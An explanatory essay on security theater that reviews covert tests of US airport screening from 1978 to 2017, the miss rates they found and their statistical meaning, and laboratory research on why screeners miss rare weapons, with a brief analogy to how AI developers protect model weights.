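# Security Theater: Covert Tests of Airport Screening and the Security of AI Labs

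## What security theater means and how airport screening is tested

In June 2015, officials told ABC News that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). To critics of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency responsible for that screening, the result looked like proof that much of what passengers go through at the airport is security theater, as they had been saying for more than a decade.

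The phrase "security theater" comes from *Beyond Fear* (2003), a book by the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier. He wrote that a security measure should give people a feeling of security in addition to the reality, but that "some countermeasures provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". He called these measures security theater. Popik's *Security Theater* quotes the passage and traces the phrase through the press. In 2007 Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, told the New York Times that taking away passengers' cigarette lighters was security theater, and the agency dropped its ban on most of them.

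*Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines security theater more strictly, as measures that make people feel more secure without doing anything to improve their security. Its examples include the guard who looks at photo IDs in an office lobby and the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001 with no bullets in their guns. But few measures do nothing at all. Even a metal detector that catches only one gun in twenty adds some security. A slightly looser definition is therefore more useful, in which security theater is any measure that gives the feeling of security while adding little or no real security.

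### Feeling and reality

*The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) starts from the observation that people can be secure without feeling secure, and can feel secure when they are not. Adding the two cases where feeling and reality agree gives four combinations. Someone who locks the door of a flat in a quiet building and sleeps soundly is safe and feels safe. A nervous flyer on a scheduled airliner is safe but feels unsafe, and may decide to drive instead, which is more dangerous. A homeowner who trusts a burglar alarm with a dead battery feels safe but is not. A pedestrian halfway across a fast road at night is unsafe and feels unsafe, and the fear is useful because it makes him hurry.

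Security theater makes people feel safer without making them safer. It does the most harm to people like the homeowner, who would otherwise have replaced the battery. It might even do the nervous flyer some good, and according to *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Schneier came to accept a version of this point about tamper-evident bottle caps.

Most of the time, he thinks, feeling and reality match. They differ when people have too few examples to learn from, or when strong emotion clouds their judgment. Crime rates will soon show whether a new kind of burglar alarm works. But if a country adopts a new defense against terrorism, and there were no attacks before it and none after, nobody can tell whether it works. A year without a hijacking looks the same whether the checkpoint stopped the hijackers or there were none. Testers stage fake attacks on airports mainly because real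 attacks are too rare to supply enough examples.

### Why officials build it

Schneier explains security theater through incentives, without assuming bad faith. After an attack, frightened people want something done that will make them feel safe. Politicians also want to act, and voters can see a new checkpoint but not a newly hired Arabic translator or a patient police inquiry. He told the Toronto Star in 2003 that elected officials worry about re-election and "need to be seen by the public as doing something".

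Officials tend to base airport screening on the last plot. They banned box cutters, then screened shoes, then confiscated liquids, each time because someone had used or planned to use the item in an attack. Schneier calls this kind of scenario a "movie-plot threat", one so specific that it frightens people more than statistics do. Defenses against such specific threats are also easy to get around. If screeners concentrate on shoes and liquids, a bomber can hide a solid explosive in other clothing, and if a government fortifies the railways, he can attack a shopping mall instead. Security researchers call this switch displacement.

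The argument shows more convincingly that these measures waste money than that they have no effect. A defense against the last plot blocks that method, and an imitator who has to find another may choose a less reliable one. Schneier considers a minor change in the attacker's tactics a poor return on billions of dollars, but that does not show that the measure has no effect. A measure that officials adopt for show may also turn out to work.

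Schneier would return airport security to its level before September 2001 and spend the money saved on investigation, intelligence and emergency response. He describes an attack as a chain of events that runs from planning, recruiting and funding through rehearsal and execution to the aftermath. Screening comes in at the execution, and it helps only if the screeners are looking for the right object. Investigation and intelligence can reach the plotters earlier, whatever their weapon or target, and emergency response limits the damage afterwards. British police arrested the "liquid bombers" in London, who planned to blow up airliners, through ordinary investigation and intelligence, and Schneier argues that the police would have made the arrests whatever the target.

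One reply to this comes from John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, whose office had run the 2015 tests. In *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee that November, Roth (2015) argued that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, because most people who commit terrorist acts are unknown to the intelligence agencies or misjudged by them. Seventeen of the nineteen September 11 hijackers were unknown. French police questioned Richard Reid, who had explosives in his shoes, and then let him board a flight to Miami. About two years before the Boston Marathon attack, the FBI had judged that one of the bombers was not a terrorist threat. Roth credited intelligence with stopping the liquid-explosives plot and with the 2010 discovery of bombs inside printer cartridges on cargo planes, but he concluded that there is "no easy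 substitute for the checkpoint" and that every passenger needs some screening.

Both men argue from a handful of chosen cases. Roth's are weak in one respect, because they are failures of intelligence and in none of them did a checkpoint stop the attacker. Reid got his shoes onto the aircraft, and the passengers and crew intervened. The cases therefore don't settle the general dispute for either side, and Schneier's own method in *Beyond Fear* is to judge one measure at a time. Harvard's *Beyond Fear*, a summary of the book, lists the five questions he would ask about each measure: what it is meant to protect, what the risks are, how well it reduces them, what new risks it creates, and how much money, convenience and liberty people give up for it. Theater may do tolerably on the last question, but it fails on how well it reduces the risks, and finding that out requires looking closely at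 how a checkpoint works.

### The checkpoint, step by step

The TSA performs or oversees screening at about 440 commercial airports, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. The screeners are usually TSA employees, but some airports use a private contractor's staff, who follow the same procedures.

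Before a passenger arrives at the airport, the TSA compares their details with government lists, and the airline encodes the result on the boarding pass. Most people get standard screening. People the agency considers high risk, including those who match lists of known or suspected terrorists, get enhanced screening. Travelers it has vetted in advance, mainly through its PreCheck program, get a faster version called expedited screening. At the checkpoint entrance, an officer checks that the photo ID and boarding pass are genuine, match each other and belong to the passenger, then directs the passenger to a lane.

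Bags go through an X-ray machine. Older machines produce a flat image, while newer computed tomography (CT) scanners produce a three-dimensional one that can be rotated 360 degrees, according to the TSA, and that software searches for explosives. Passengers in lanes with CT scanners can leave laptops and liquids packed. AFAR, a travel magazine, reports that 1,162 of these scanners are installed in 296 airports. If something in the image looks wrong, an officer opens the bag.

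Meanwhile the passenger walks through either a metal detector or a body scanner. A metal detector detects only metal, while a body scanner uses millimeter waves to look for both metallic and nonmetallic objects under clothing. Most passengers may decline the scanner and have a physical search instead, according to the TSA. Passengers in expedited screening usually go through only the metal detector.

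An alarm from any of these machines leads to a further check, which may be a pat-down, a search of the bag or a test for traces of explosive. According to TSA's *What to Know Before You Go*, the vast majority of passengers never receive a pat-down, because officers use it mainly to resolve alarms. Enhanced screening includes a pat-down even without an alarm. Checked luggage goes through a separate system, in which machines measure the physical characteristics of objects in the bag and raise an alarm on those that resemble explosives.

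The machines only flag a possible threat, and an officer still has to find it. For an item hidden on the body, the chance of catching it is the chance that the scanner raises an alarm multiplied by the chance that the pat-down then finds the item. If the scanner raised an alarm on 80 percent of hidden devices and the pat-down found 80 percent of those, the checkpoint would stop 64 percent of them. These figures are invented for illustration, since the government classifies the real ones.

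### Covert tests, detection rates and miss rates

In a covert test of airport screening, officials pose as passengers and try, unannounced, to get a forbidden item through. Journalists often call the testers a red team, a broader term for people whose job is to attack a defense as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses.

In the covert tests GAO describes, planners write a scenario that specifies the item, the hiding place and the route, such as an explosive device in a shoe that the tester wears through the checkpoint. Program managers tell the airport's senior TSA official and the local police that testing is about to begin, presumably to avoid an armed response to a fake bomb, but the screeners are not supposed to know. The tester joins the line with the item on the body or in a carry-on bag, or puts it in checked luggage. Afterwards, the testers usually meet the officers and supervisors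 to discuss what happened. By law, an officer who fails must complete remedial training before returning to that screening task. Before 2016, some testers from the TSA's Inspection office kept returning to the same airports, where screeners might have recognized them.

What a test measures depends on who designs it. TSA's Inspection office looks for holes anywhere in the system, including the machines and the rules themselves. Another TSA office, Security Operations, has tested only whether officers follow the procedures, though in 2018 the agency began moving all its covert testing to Inspection. The DHS inspector general, who is outside the TSA, also runs tests. TSA's *Report Encourages Process Improvements, Validates Testing Methodology* (2008) said Inspection's program was "not a test of how good our officers are". That distinction is reasonable, because a test with a device that the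 procedures offer no way of finding is a fair test of the system but not of the officer.

The detection rate is the share of test items that the defense finds, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't find. With 67 misses in 70 attempts, the miss rate is 95.7 percent, which the press reported as 95 percent, and the detection rate is 4.3 percent.

Both rates describe only test items, and a rate applies only to the scenario tested. When Inspection ran 280 tests at larger airports with assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags, the result was of little use for judging how often officers would miss a gun under a coat. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the guns that officers confiscate, because nobody knows how many they overlook, and a traveler who forgot about a pistol has not hidden it as a tester would. A miss rate also leaves out false alarms. A scanner that sounded for every passenger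 would miss nothing, but it would not help officers tell who was carrying a weapon.

DHS classifies the results, so GAO left them out of its public report. The 2015 number is public because officials gave it to ABC News and other officials then confirmed it, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Schneier distrusts this kind of secrecy and suspects that people who refuse to disclose how a system works are usually embarrassed by it. Roth was willing to embarrass the TSA, but he told Congress that it "justifiably" classifies validated results. Both have a point, because publishing a list of what gets through would help an attacker, but without the results the public cannot tell whether a checkpoint works or is only theater.

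### Detection, prevention and reassurance

Critics who call the airport checkpoint security theater often fail to distinguish between whether it detects threats, whether it prevents attacks, and whether it reassures people. A checkpoint can do one of these well and another badly.

Schneier distinguished detecting weapons from preventing attacks. For years, reports of missed guns did not bother him, because when screeners catch someone with a bomb, the police come and the plot is probably over. Screeners therefore only need to be good enough for deterrence, which means that attackers don't try because they expect to fail or be caught. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, Schneier (2015) held that a 95 percent failure rate was different, "because you can build a plot around sneaking something past the TSA". For example, a plot might need four people to each carry a weapon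 through, with independent chances of being caught. All four would get through about one time in sixteen if screeners caught half of such attempts, but about four times in five if they missed 95 percent.

Still, deterrence depends on the miss rate an attacker expects. A poor checkpoint with a good reputation may deter attackers for years, until someone publishes its test results, and an excellent one may only shift an attack to another target, such as a shopping mall. A covert test cannot measure deterrence or displacement, or how passengers feel. You might feel safer when you see people take off their shoes at the metal detector, Schneier writes in an earlier essay, "or you might not". The sections on airports cover detection, prevention and reassurance in that order.

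People now ask the same questions about AI developers, especially about how they protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. Developers publish descriptions of how they guard the weights, but readers of those descriptions are much like airport passengers, who can see the scanner but cannot know how often it misses something.

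## Covert tests of US airport checkpoints since 1978

US government agents have been trying to get hidden weapons past airport screeners since at least 1978, when the screeners still worked for the airlines or their contractors. The publicly known miss rates range from 13 percent to almost 96 percent. We can't conclude from these rates that screening has steadily got worse, because the testers, hidden objects and airports changed from one set of tests to the next, and most years have no public rate.

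### The airlines' screeners, 1978 to 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made passenger screening compulsory in 1973 after a wave of hijackings. It left the work to the airlines, most of which hired security companies. To test the screening, FAA agents posed as passengers and carried standard test objects, such as guns, in their hand luggage or on their bodies. If a screener missed one, the FAA could fine the airline, by up to $11,000 as of 2000. The agents also carried simulated bombs, which were harder to spot, but the FAA regarded those tests as training and issued no fines for them.

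In 1978 screeners missed 13 percent of the objects that agents had hidden in carry-on bags. According to GAO, FAA and the airlines considered that "significant and alarming," and the next year a joint task force blamed high turnover, low pay and poor training. In April 1987 GAO reported that screeners had missed the object in 496 of 2,419 FAA tests at major airports, or about 20 percent. Detection ranged from 34 percent in the worst FAA region to 99 percent in the best. That gap is too wide to be luck unless the worst region had only a handful of tests.

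In 1997 FAA began to treat its test results as sensitive security information, which it could not release to the public. When senators asked GAO how well screeners had detected test objects since 1990, GAO had to answer in a separate report with limited distribution. In public it could say only that detection was not improving and in some cases was getting worse. GAO also knew of two simulated bombs, used to test screeners, that had passed the checkpoint and been carried aboard aircraft.

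The public version of the report, which GAO issued in June 2000, is mostly about causes, with turnover first. From May 1998 through April 1999, screener turnover averaged 126 percent at 19 large airports, and in St. Louis it was 416 percent. At one airport, only 142 of the 993 people who completed the training over about a year still worked there at the end. Many screening companies at the largest airports paid new screeners $6 an hour or less, and at one airport a fast-food restaurant paid better. FAA required only 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job. The work was also monotonous, and screeners almost never saw what they were looking for, which makes people more likely to miss it (the prevalence effect).

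For comparison, GAO visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Most of these countries trained their screeners for longer than the US did and paid them more, about $14 an hour in Belgium. The government or the airport was responsible for screening, and none of the five had turnover above about 50 percent. FAA had run a joint test with one of the five countries, which GAO did not name, using the same procedures and test objects. The other country's screeners found the objects at more than twice the rate of American screeners.

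The published comparison of foreign and American screeners reveals more than FAA's secrecy rules were meant to allow. If the foreign screeners found over twice the American share of test objects, the Americans must have found fewer than half, since no one can find more than 100 percent. American screeners had found 80 percent in 1987, though the joint test may have used objects that were harder to find. GAO did not attribute the better foreign result to pay or training, because the countries would not share their performance data. FAA officials also said that measures travelers accept elsewhere may be unacceptable in the United States.

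Secrecy also made it harder to notice when FAA's own measure of progress was wrong. FAA reported a single detection rate for carry-on bags, which combined tests using standard objects with harder tests using simulated bombs. In 1999 it ran more of the easier tests and fewer of the harder ones, and the combined rate rose. Hypothetically, if screeners found 80 percent of guns and 30 percent of bombs in both years, the combined rate would be 55 percent when half the tests used bombs and 70 percent when only a fifth did. GAO concluded that FAA had shown progress when there was none and recommended separate goals for the two kinds of test. FAA refused, partly because its parent department wanted to limit the number of goals.

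### Los Angeles, Chicago and San Francisco

The press later published some of the missing rates. In October 2007 USA Today obtained a classified TSA report, and AviationPros preserves its story as *Most fake bombs missed by screeners* (2007). According to the story, screeners missed about 40 percent of fake bombs in the late 1990s and 60 percent in tests early in 2002. Later that year, shortly after the TSA took over the checkpoints, they missed 24 percent of a mixture of fake bombs, dynamite and guns. The drop from 60 to 24 percent doesn't establish that screening improved under the TSA, because the second set of tests included guns. FAA's combined rate has the same defect.

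The classified report covered three airports that the TSA had used as case studies. Screeners missed about 75 percent of the fake bombs and bomb parts in about 70 tests at Los Angeles, and about 60 percent in 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. At San Francisco, where a private company did the screening under TSA supervision, they missed about 20 percent in 145 tests. Testers hid a detonator in the lining of a briefcase, inert explosives inside CD players, and a fake plastic explosive with a battery in a hollowed-out book. One tester had bomb residue on his shoelaces.

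SecurityInfoWatch's *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* (2007) reported that the TSA confirmed these results and said its investigators had run the tests between October 2005 and September 2006. The agency's spokeswoman, Ellen Howe, called the rates at Los Angeles and Chicago "somewhat misleading" because screeners had improved since. Kip Hawley, the head of the agency, told a House hearing that the tests had become harder because testers now carried bomb components, some no bigger than a pen cap, instead of complete bombs. This is a fair defense against the charge that screeners were getting worse. The harder tests were also more useful, since a terrorist might well bring the parts on board and assemble the bomb in the cabin. But the change does not explain why San Francisco did so much better in the same program.

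Gerald Berry, president of the company that ran the San Francisco checkpoints, attributed the result there to practice, saying that everyone knew they were "being watched and tested constantly" (Schneier, 2007, *New TSA Report*). At O'Hare, by contrast, the checkpoints were too congested and wide for supervisors to monitor the screeners. Schneier approved of repeated testing, and the TSA copied the approach. Howe said that by October 2007 the agency was running 2,500 tests a day nationwide, "literally in every lane, every shift, every day", and that the tests had brought an overall improvement. The TSA did not release the results, so outsiders could not check the improvement.

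Another possible explanation is that the screeners knew about the tests in advance. San Francisco's screeners had previously been warned of covert tests, and had used the airport's security cameras to follow the testers to the checkpoint. The DHS inspector general also found that in 2004 screeners at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, had known about tests beforehand and had been given descriptions of the testers, the objects and the hiding places. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2006 tests at San Francisco. But very good results most need checking for leaks, because a covert test is worthless if the screeners know about it.

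Advocates of private screening instead concluded from San Francisco that companies do the job better than the government. The 2015 tests offer some evidence against that.

### The 2015 leak

The DHS inspector general's office had run its own covert tests throughout this period. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) counted eight such audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. In 2011 testers found significant weaknesses in an earlier generation of body scanners, and in 2014 they found weaknesses in checked-luggage screening. The public heard little about these audits because the office published only brief summaries.

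That changed on June 1, 2015, when ABC News reported the 67 failures in 70 tests. Fishel and colleagues got the number from unnamed officials briefed on the inspector general's findings. In one test they described, a tester set off the metal detector, but the officer who patted him down did not find the fake bomb taped to his back.

Fox 13 Now's *TSA screeners failed 67 of 70 undercover tests to catch bombs, firearms* (2015) reports that a government official, also unnamed, then confirmed the number to CNN. Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, neither confirmed nor disputed it. In a statement that evening, which Fox News quoted, he said, "The numbers in these reports never look good out of context." He had ordered the TSA to revise its screening procedures, retrain every officer, and retest the screening equipment at airports across the country.

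Johnson also removed Melvin Carraway, the acting head of the TSA. The Washington Examiner's *Acting TSA chief out after security test miscues* (2015) reports that Carraway was moved immediately to the department's Office of State and Local Law Enforcement. Senators John Thune and Bill Nelson each spoke with Johnson that night. Their *Joint Thune and Nelson Statement on TSA Checkpoint Test Failure*, issued afterwards, gives the figure of 67 out of 70 as fact and asks for briefings from the department and the inspector general.

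The figure of 67 of 70 was leaked, and two senators repeated it under their own names after talking to the secretary. Roth would not discuss it at a Senate hearing on June 9, 2015. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* (2016), records him saying that he knew of the media reports but that the details were classified. The figure is probably right, since the secretary dismissed an agency head within hours of its publication and complained only about its context, but nobody outside the government can check it.

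The official report, OIG-15-150, came out that September. The one-page public version of DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015; the misprint is in the original title) leaves out the number of tests, the names of the airports and all the results. It explains that the auditors were testing how well the body scanners, the software that marks suspicious spots on a generic outline of the passenger, and the officers who follow up on those marks would together find a hidden threat. The report made one recommendation, which the public version does not disclose.

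Roth gave more detail in testimony to Congress, first in the Senate on September 29 and then in the House on November 3. He said in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015) that the auditors had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, some of them very large, and that the results were "disappointing and troubling". The technology and the TSA's procedures had failed, and people had made mistakes. The results were consistent across all eight airports, including those with private screeners. That counts against the idea that private companies would solve the problem, although Roth published no rates for individual airports and might have called the results consistent even if private screeners had done modestly better.

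### Reconciling the accounts

Inspector General Roth told Congress that auditors from his own office, "without any special knowledge or training", carried out the tests at eight airports. ABC News instead reported that Homeland Security "red teams" had tested dozens of the busiest airports, and the Washington Examiner reported tests at almost all the busiest. Roth's account is more reliable because he was in charge of the testing, gave his House testimony under oath, and had no reason to understate the sample. The reporters were relying on people who had heard a briefing. The phrase "red team" may also have misled readers, since it suggests experts.

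The difference matters because of an argument the TSA made in 2013, when its administrator, John Pistole, told a House hearing that the agency's red teams were like "super terrorists", who knew the screening procedures exactly and could hide things in ways that not even the best terrorists could. ABC News repeated the remark in its 2015 story. The description may be fair to the TSA's own specialist testers, but it doesn't apply to Roth's auditors, who had no special training. A trained attacker who had studied the checkpoint should expect to get through at least as often as they did.

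Some people also mistook the inspector general's September findings for the results of a second round of tests. The Washington Times (2015) wrote that the findings came "after a June disclosure of major security failures". At the House hearing in November, Representative John Mica spoke of covert testing "in September 2015", but Roth's office had done the tests earlier and finished and distributed its report that month.

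The leaked results and the inspector general's later report almost certainly describe the same round of tests. When the figure leaked in June, another official told CNN that the inspector general's report was still being written and would come out later in the summer. A week later, Senator Thomas Carper said he looked forward to reading it. At a hearing in November, Peter Neffenger, the new head of the TSA, said the inspector general's findings had "unfortunately" leaked to the media that spring. Roth, who testified at the same hearing, listed his office's earlier covert tests from 2011, 2012 and 2014. He listed no separate checkpoint test from early 2015, which would be a strange omission if the leaked tests had been a different set. The public record doesn't directly link the 70 tests to the eight airports, because the inspector general's office does not disclose the number of tests. If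 both belong to the same round, the auditors ran an average of about nine tests per airport.

### The TSA's reply

Neffenger accepted the inspector general's findings but said that the tests "focused on an element of the aviation security system", the body scanner, and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth had already told the committee that his auditors had tested the whole checkpoint in real conditions, not separate parts of it, and that it would be misleading to imply that the results did not reflect the effectiveness of aviation security as a whole.

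Neffenger and Roth each claimed somewhat too much. The tests covered the scanner, the software and the officers together, so Neffenger's "element" was most of what a passenger with something under his clothes would meet at the checkpoint. But Roth's tests did not cover the cockpit doors, the watchlists or the air marshals, so they could not measure aviation security as a whole. Roth told the committee that his 2011 test of the older scanners had been "far broader".

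They also disagreed about causes. Roth listed the technology among the failures, while Neffenger said that the scanners performed to the expected standard when officers used them properly. He thought that officers were under pressure to clear passengers quickly, even without fully resolving an alarm, that many did not fully understand what the equipment could do, and that some procedures for resolving alarms were inadequate. The case of the tester with the bomb taped to his back fits this account, since the alarm sounded but the pat-down failed. In August and September 2015 the TSA gave every frontline officer new training on these points.

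Rebecca Roering, the TSA manager in charge of inspections at Minneapolis-St. Paul airport, told the Senate committee that the agency had hired former airline executives who cared more about waiting times than about detection. She said a long checkpoint line required an immediate report, an analysis and corrective action. An officer who failed a covert test received only basic remedial training, and the failure counted toward no performance measure. There were so few tests and so many officers that some officers might never be tested. This seems inconsistent with the 2,500 tests a day that the TSA had claimed eight years before. Either the agency had cut back on testing or the earlier number included much simpler checks than a tester with a hidden bomb.

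Some criticism of the TSA was unsound. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*, Representative Jason Chaffetz complained that the agency had spent over $540 million on baggage screening equipment and that "the failure rate today is higher than it was in 2007". But that money paid for machines that screen checked luggage, which the 2015 checkpoint tests did not involve, and the 2007 rates came from different testers, looking for different things, at three airports.

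### What 67 of 70 measures

With a sample of only 70, chance affects the result, and on another day the auditors might have recorded 64 failures, or 69. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true rate. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of tests. With p = 0.957 and n = 70, the range runs from 91.0 to 100.4 percent, which is impossible at the upper end because a miss rate can't exceed 100 percent. The formula is known to be unreliable so close to that limit. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives about 88 to 98.5 percent.

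The table applies the same method to the older tests for which both the number of tests and the miss rate are available. Both figures are approximate for 2005–06.

| Tests | Tested by | Number of tests | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major US airports, published 1987 | FAA | 2,419 | 20.5% | 19–22% |
| Los Angeles, 2005–06 | TSA | 70 | 75% | 64–84% |
| Chicago O'Hare, 2005–06 | TSA | 75 | 60% | 49–70% |
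| San Francisco, 2005–06 | TSA | 145 | 20% | 14–27% |
| Eight airports, 2015 (leaked) | DHS inspector general | 70 | 95.7% | 88–98.5% |

San Francisco's advantage in 2005–06 is too large to be chance, whatever its cause, but the gap between Los Angeles and Chicago might be. The 2015 rate is higher than any of the others by more than chance would explain. The intervals account only for chance within one kind of test, not for differences between tests, such as that between an FAA agent's standard gun in a bag and whatever Roth's auditors hid under their clothes.

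The calculation also assumes that the tests were independent, which they probably weren't entirely. If a gap in the pat-down procedure lets through anything hidden in a particular place, ten tests with that hiding place reveal little more than one. Roth said that his auditors used different methods of concealment, which reduces this problem, but the number of methods is not public. If the 70 tests carried only as much information as 35 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 83 to 99 percent. Even at the low end, screeners would be missing more than four out of five items.

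How representative the tests were is a separate problem. The auditors picked the airports, the items and the hiding places, presumably to find weaknesses. The result is the chance that screeners miss one of those items when a prepared tester brings it to one of those checkpoints, not the share of all forbidden items that get past the TSA.

To destroy an airliner, a bomber has to build a device without the police noticing, get it through the checkpoint and make it work on board. Covert tests of checkpoints address only the second step. The bomber's chance of success is roughly the product of his chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has a 30 percent chance of building a device undetected, a 95 percent chance of getting it past the screeners, and a 50 percent chance that it explodes. He succeeds about 14 percent of the time. If better screening cut his chance at the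 checkpoint to 50 percent, he would succeed 7.5 percent of the time. A 95 percent miss rate therefore doesn't mean that 95 percent of attacks would succeed, though halving the miss rate would roughly halve the risk.

DHS made a version of this argument when the figure leaked. Its statement listed the other layers of protection, including intelligence, watchlists, dogs, reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and armed pilots. This was a reasonable answer to people who were afraid to fly, but a weaker one to the inspector general, because he had asked whether the checkpoint finds hidden weapons, which strong cockpit doors don't affect.

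A real attacker might do better or worse than the auditors did. He could rehearse for months and use methods that they never thought of. But unlike an auditor, he would face prison if caught, and he may be visibly frightened in the line. A fake bomb may also lack the chemical traces that a swab or a dog would detect on a real one, unless the testers add them. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

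### The 2017 retest and the repairs

Roth's office tested the checkpoints again two years later. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), a summary dated September 27, reports weaknesses in the officers' performance, the equipment and the procedures, the same three areas as in 2015. It doesn't give a rate or the number of tests. It makes eight recommendations, up from one, though that may only be because the second audit looked at more of the checkpoint.

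This result also leaked, but less precisely. In November 2017 ABC News asked a source familiar with the classified report whether the failure rate had been 80 percent, and the source said that was "in the ballpark". A fall from about 96 to about 80 percent would mean that screeners caught roughly one item in five, up from one in twenty-three two years earlier, which would be a real improvement but still a very poor result. An unnamed source agreeing to a reporter's guess is much weaker evidence than a count, though, and without the number of tests or the items used, we can't tell how much of the change came from the new training.

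The record on checked luggage gives reason to doubt that repairs work in general. The inspector general's office tested that system in 2009 and again in 2014 and found no noticeable improvement, although the TSA had spent about $550 million on equipment and training in between. The TSA also had no process for finding out why its machines had failed a test. According to HSToday, a later covert test led to three undisclosed recommendations, and the TSA agreed with all of them.

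Jennifer Grover of GAO told the House committee in November 2015 that her office had made 80 recommendations to the TSA in six years, and that the agency had accepted nearly all of them and fully carried out more than three-quarters. Yet GAO kept finding new weaknesses every year. Grover thought the underlying problem was that the TSA started programs without good evidence that they worked, so fixing GAO's findings one at a time would never be enough. For example, the TSA had tested its body scanners in the laboratory without examining how officers used them at airports, and a good scanner is of little use if the officer does a poor pat-down after the alarm.

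GAO's 2019 audit of the TSA's own covert tests examined what happened to the weaknesses those tests found. In 2015 the TSA had set up a formal process for fixing weaknesses that involved several of its offices. Its Inspection office, which runs the covert tests, had since submitted nine weaknesses, but by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them through the process. In some cases it had taken up to seven months just to decide which office should be responsible. The TSA may have dealt with parts of the nine in other ways. The process had no deadlines, and GAO recommended that the TSA set some.

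## Laboratory experiments on why screeners miss weapons

A covert test measures how often a checkpoint fails but can't easily show why. The officer who let the fake bomb through may have been tired, badly trained or hurried by a long line, or the machine may have shown nothing. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one condition, hold the rest steady and see whether the misses change. They have most often studied the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

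### The prevalence effect

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the founding experiment. Twelve paid volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer, in pictures that imitated bag X-rays, with semi-transparent gray photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. They played for points and learned after each answer whether it was right. A tool appeared in 50 percent of one set of 200 pictures, 10 percent of another set of 200, and 1 percent of a set of 2,000.

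The volunteers made errors on 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Nearly all the errors were misses. The 30 percent figure is based on only about 240 chances to find a tool, 20 for each volunteer, but the rise is much too large to be luck. The volunteers also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after a long run of pictures without a tool, people give up before they have looked long enough to find one.

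Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with volunteers looking for guns and knives in realistic X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 20 percent of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and 46 percent when one bag in fifty did.

Bombs at a real checkpoint are far rarer than one in fifty, and no laboratory could pay volunteers to search enough images to reproduce that rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, got closer by analyzing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a mobile game whose players look for illegal items in X-rayed bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found those only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of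 the time. Part of the gap may arise because players don't know what the rarest items look like, which would be a problem at a checkpoint too.

Finding other prohibited items doesn't seem to help screeners find weapons. In one of the 2007 experiments, 44 percent of the bags contained a water bottle that the volunteers had to report, and they still missed the rare guns as often as before. An officer who finds bottles all day is therefore probably no better at finding a bomb.

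### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might miss more threats. It assumes each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence of a threat, expressed as a single number. This number averages 0 for harmless bags and something higher for bags with a threat. Both kinds of bag follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so a harmless bag full of cables may look more suspicious than a bag with a well-hidden bomb.

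Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and it measures how well the screener can tell threats from harmless bags. The criterion is the amount of evidence the screener needs before saying "threat". A sharper image or better training can raise sensitivity, which allows fewer mistakes of both kinds, while moving the criterion reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

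Suppose sensitivity stays at 3 and ten bags in every thousand contain a threat. The table shows what happens as the screener demands more evidence before flagging a bag.

| Criterion | Threats missed | Harmless bags flagged | Mistakes per 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67 |
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 9 |
| 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% | 6 |

The sensitivity is invented, but the first two miss rates are close to the 7 and 30 percent in the 2005 experiment. The screener can tell the bags apart equally well in the first two rows, but the miss rate more than quadruples from the first to the second. The total number of mistakes falls sharply, because almost all the bags are harmless and the screener now lets them through.

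The best criterion depends on how rare threats are and on how bad each mistake is. If p is the share of bags with a threat, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)].

When half the bags contain a threat and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the logarithm is zero and the criterion is 1.5. When only one bag in a hundred contains a threat, the criterion rises to 3.03 (the last row of the table), and a screener who only wanted to be right as often as possible would miss about half the threats. If a miss counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at that rate would be 1.5 again.

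A missed bomb is far more than 99 times worse than an unnecessary bag search, but far fewer than one in a hundred bags contain a bomb. Officers see each false alarm lengthen the line immediately, and managers at some airports were watching the line closely, but almost no officer will ever learn that a bomb got through.

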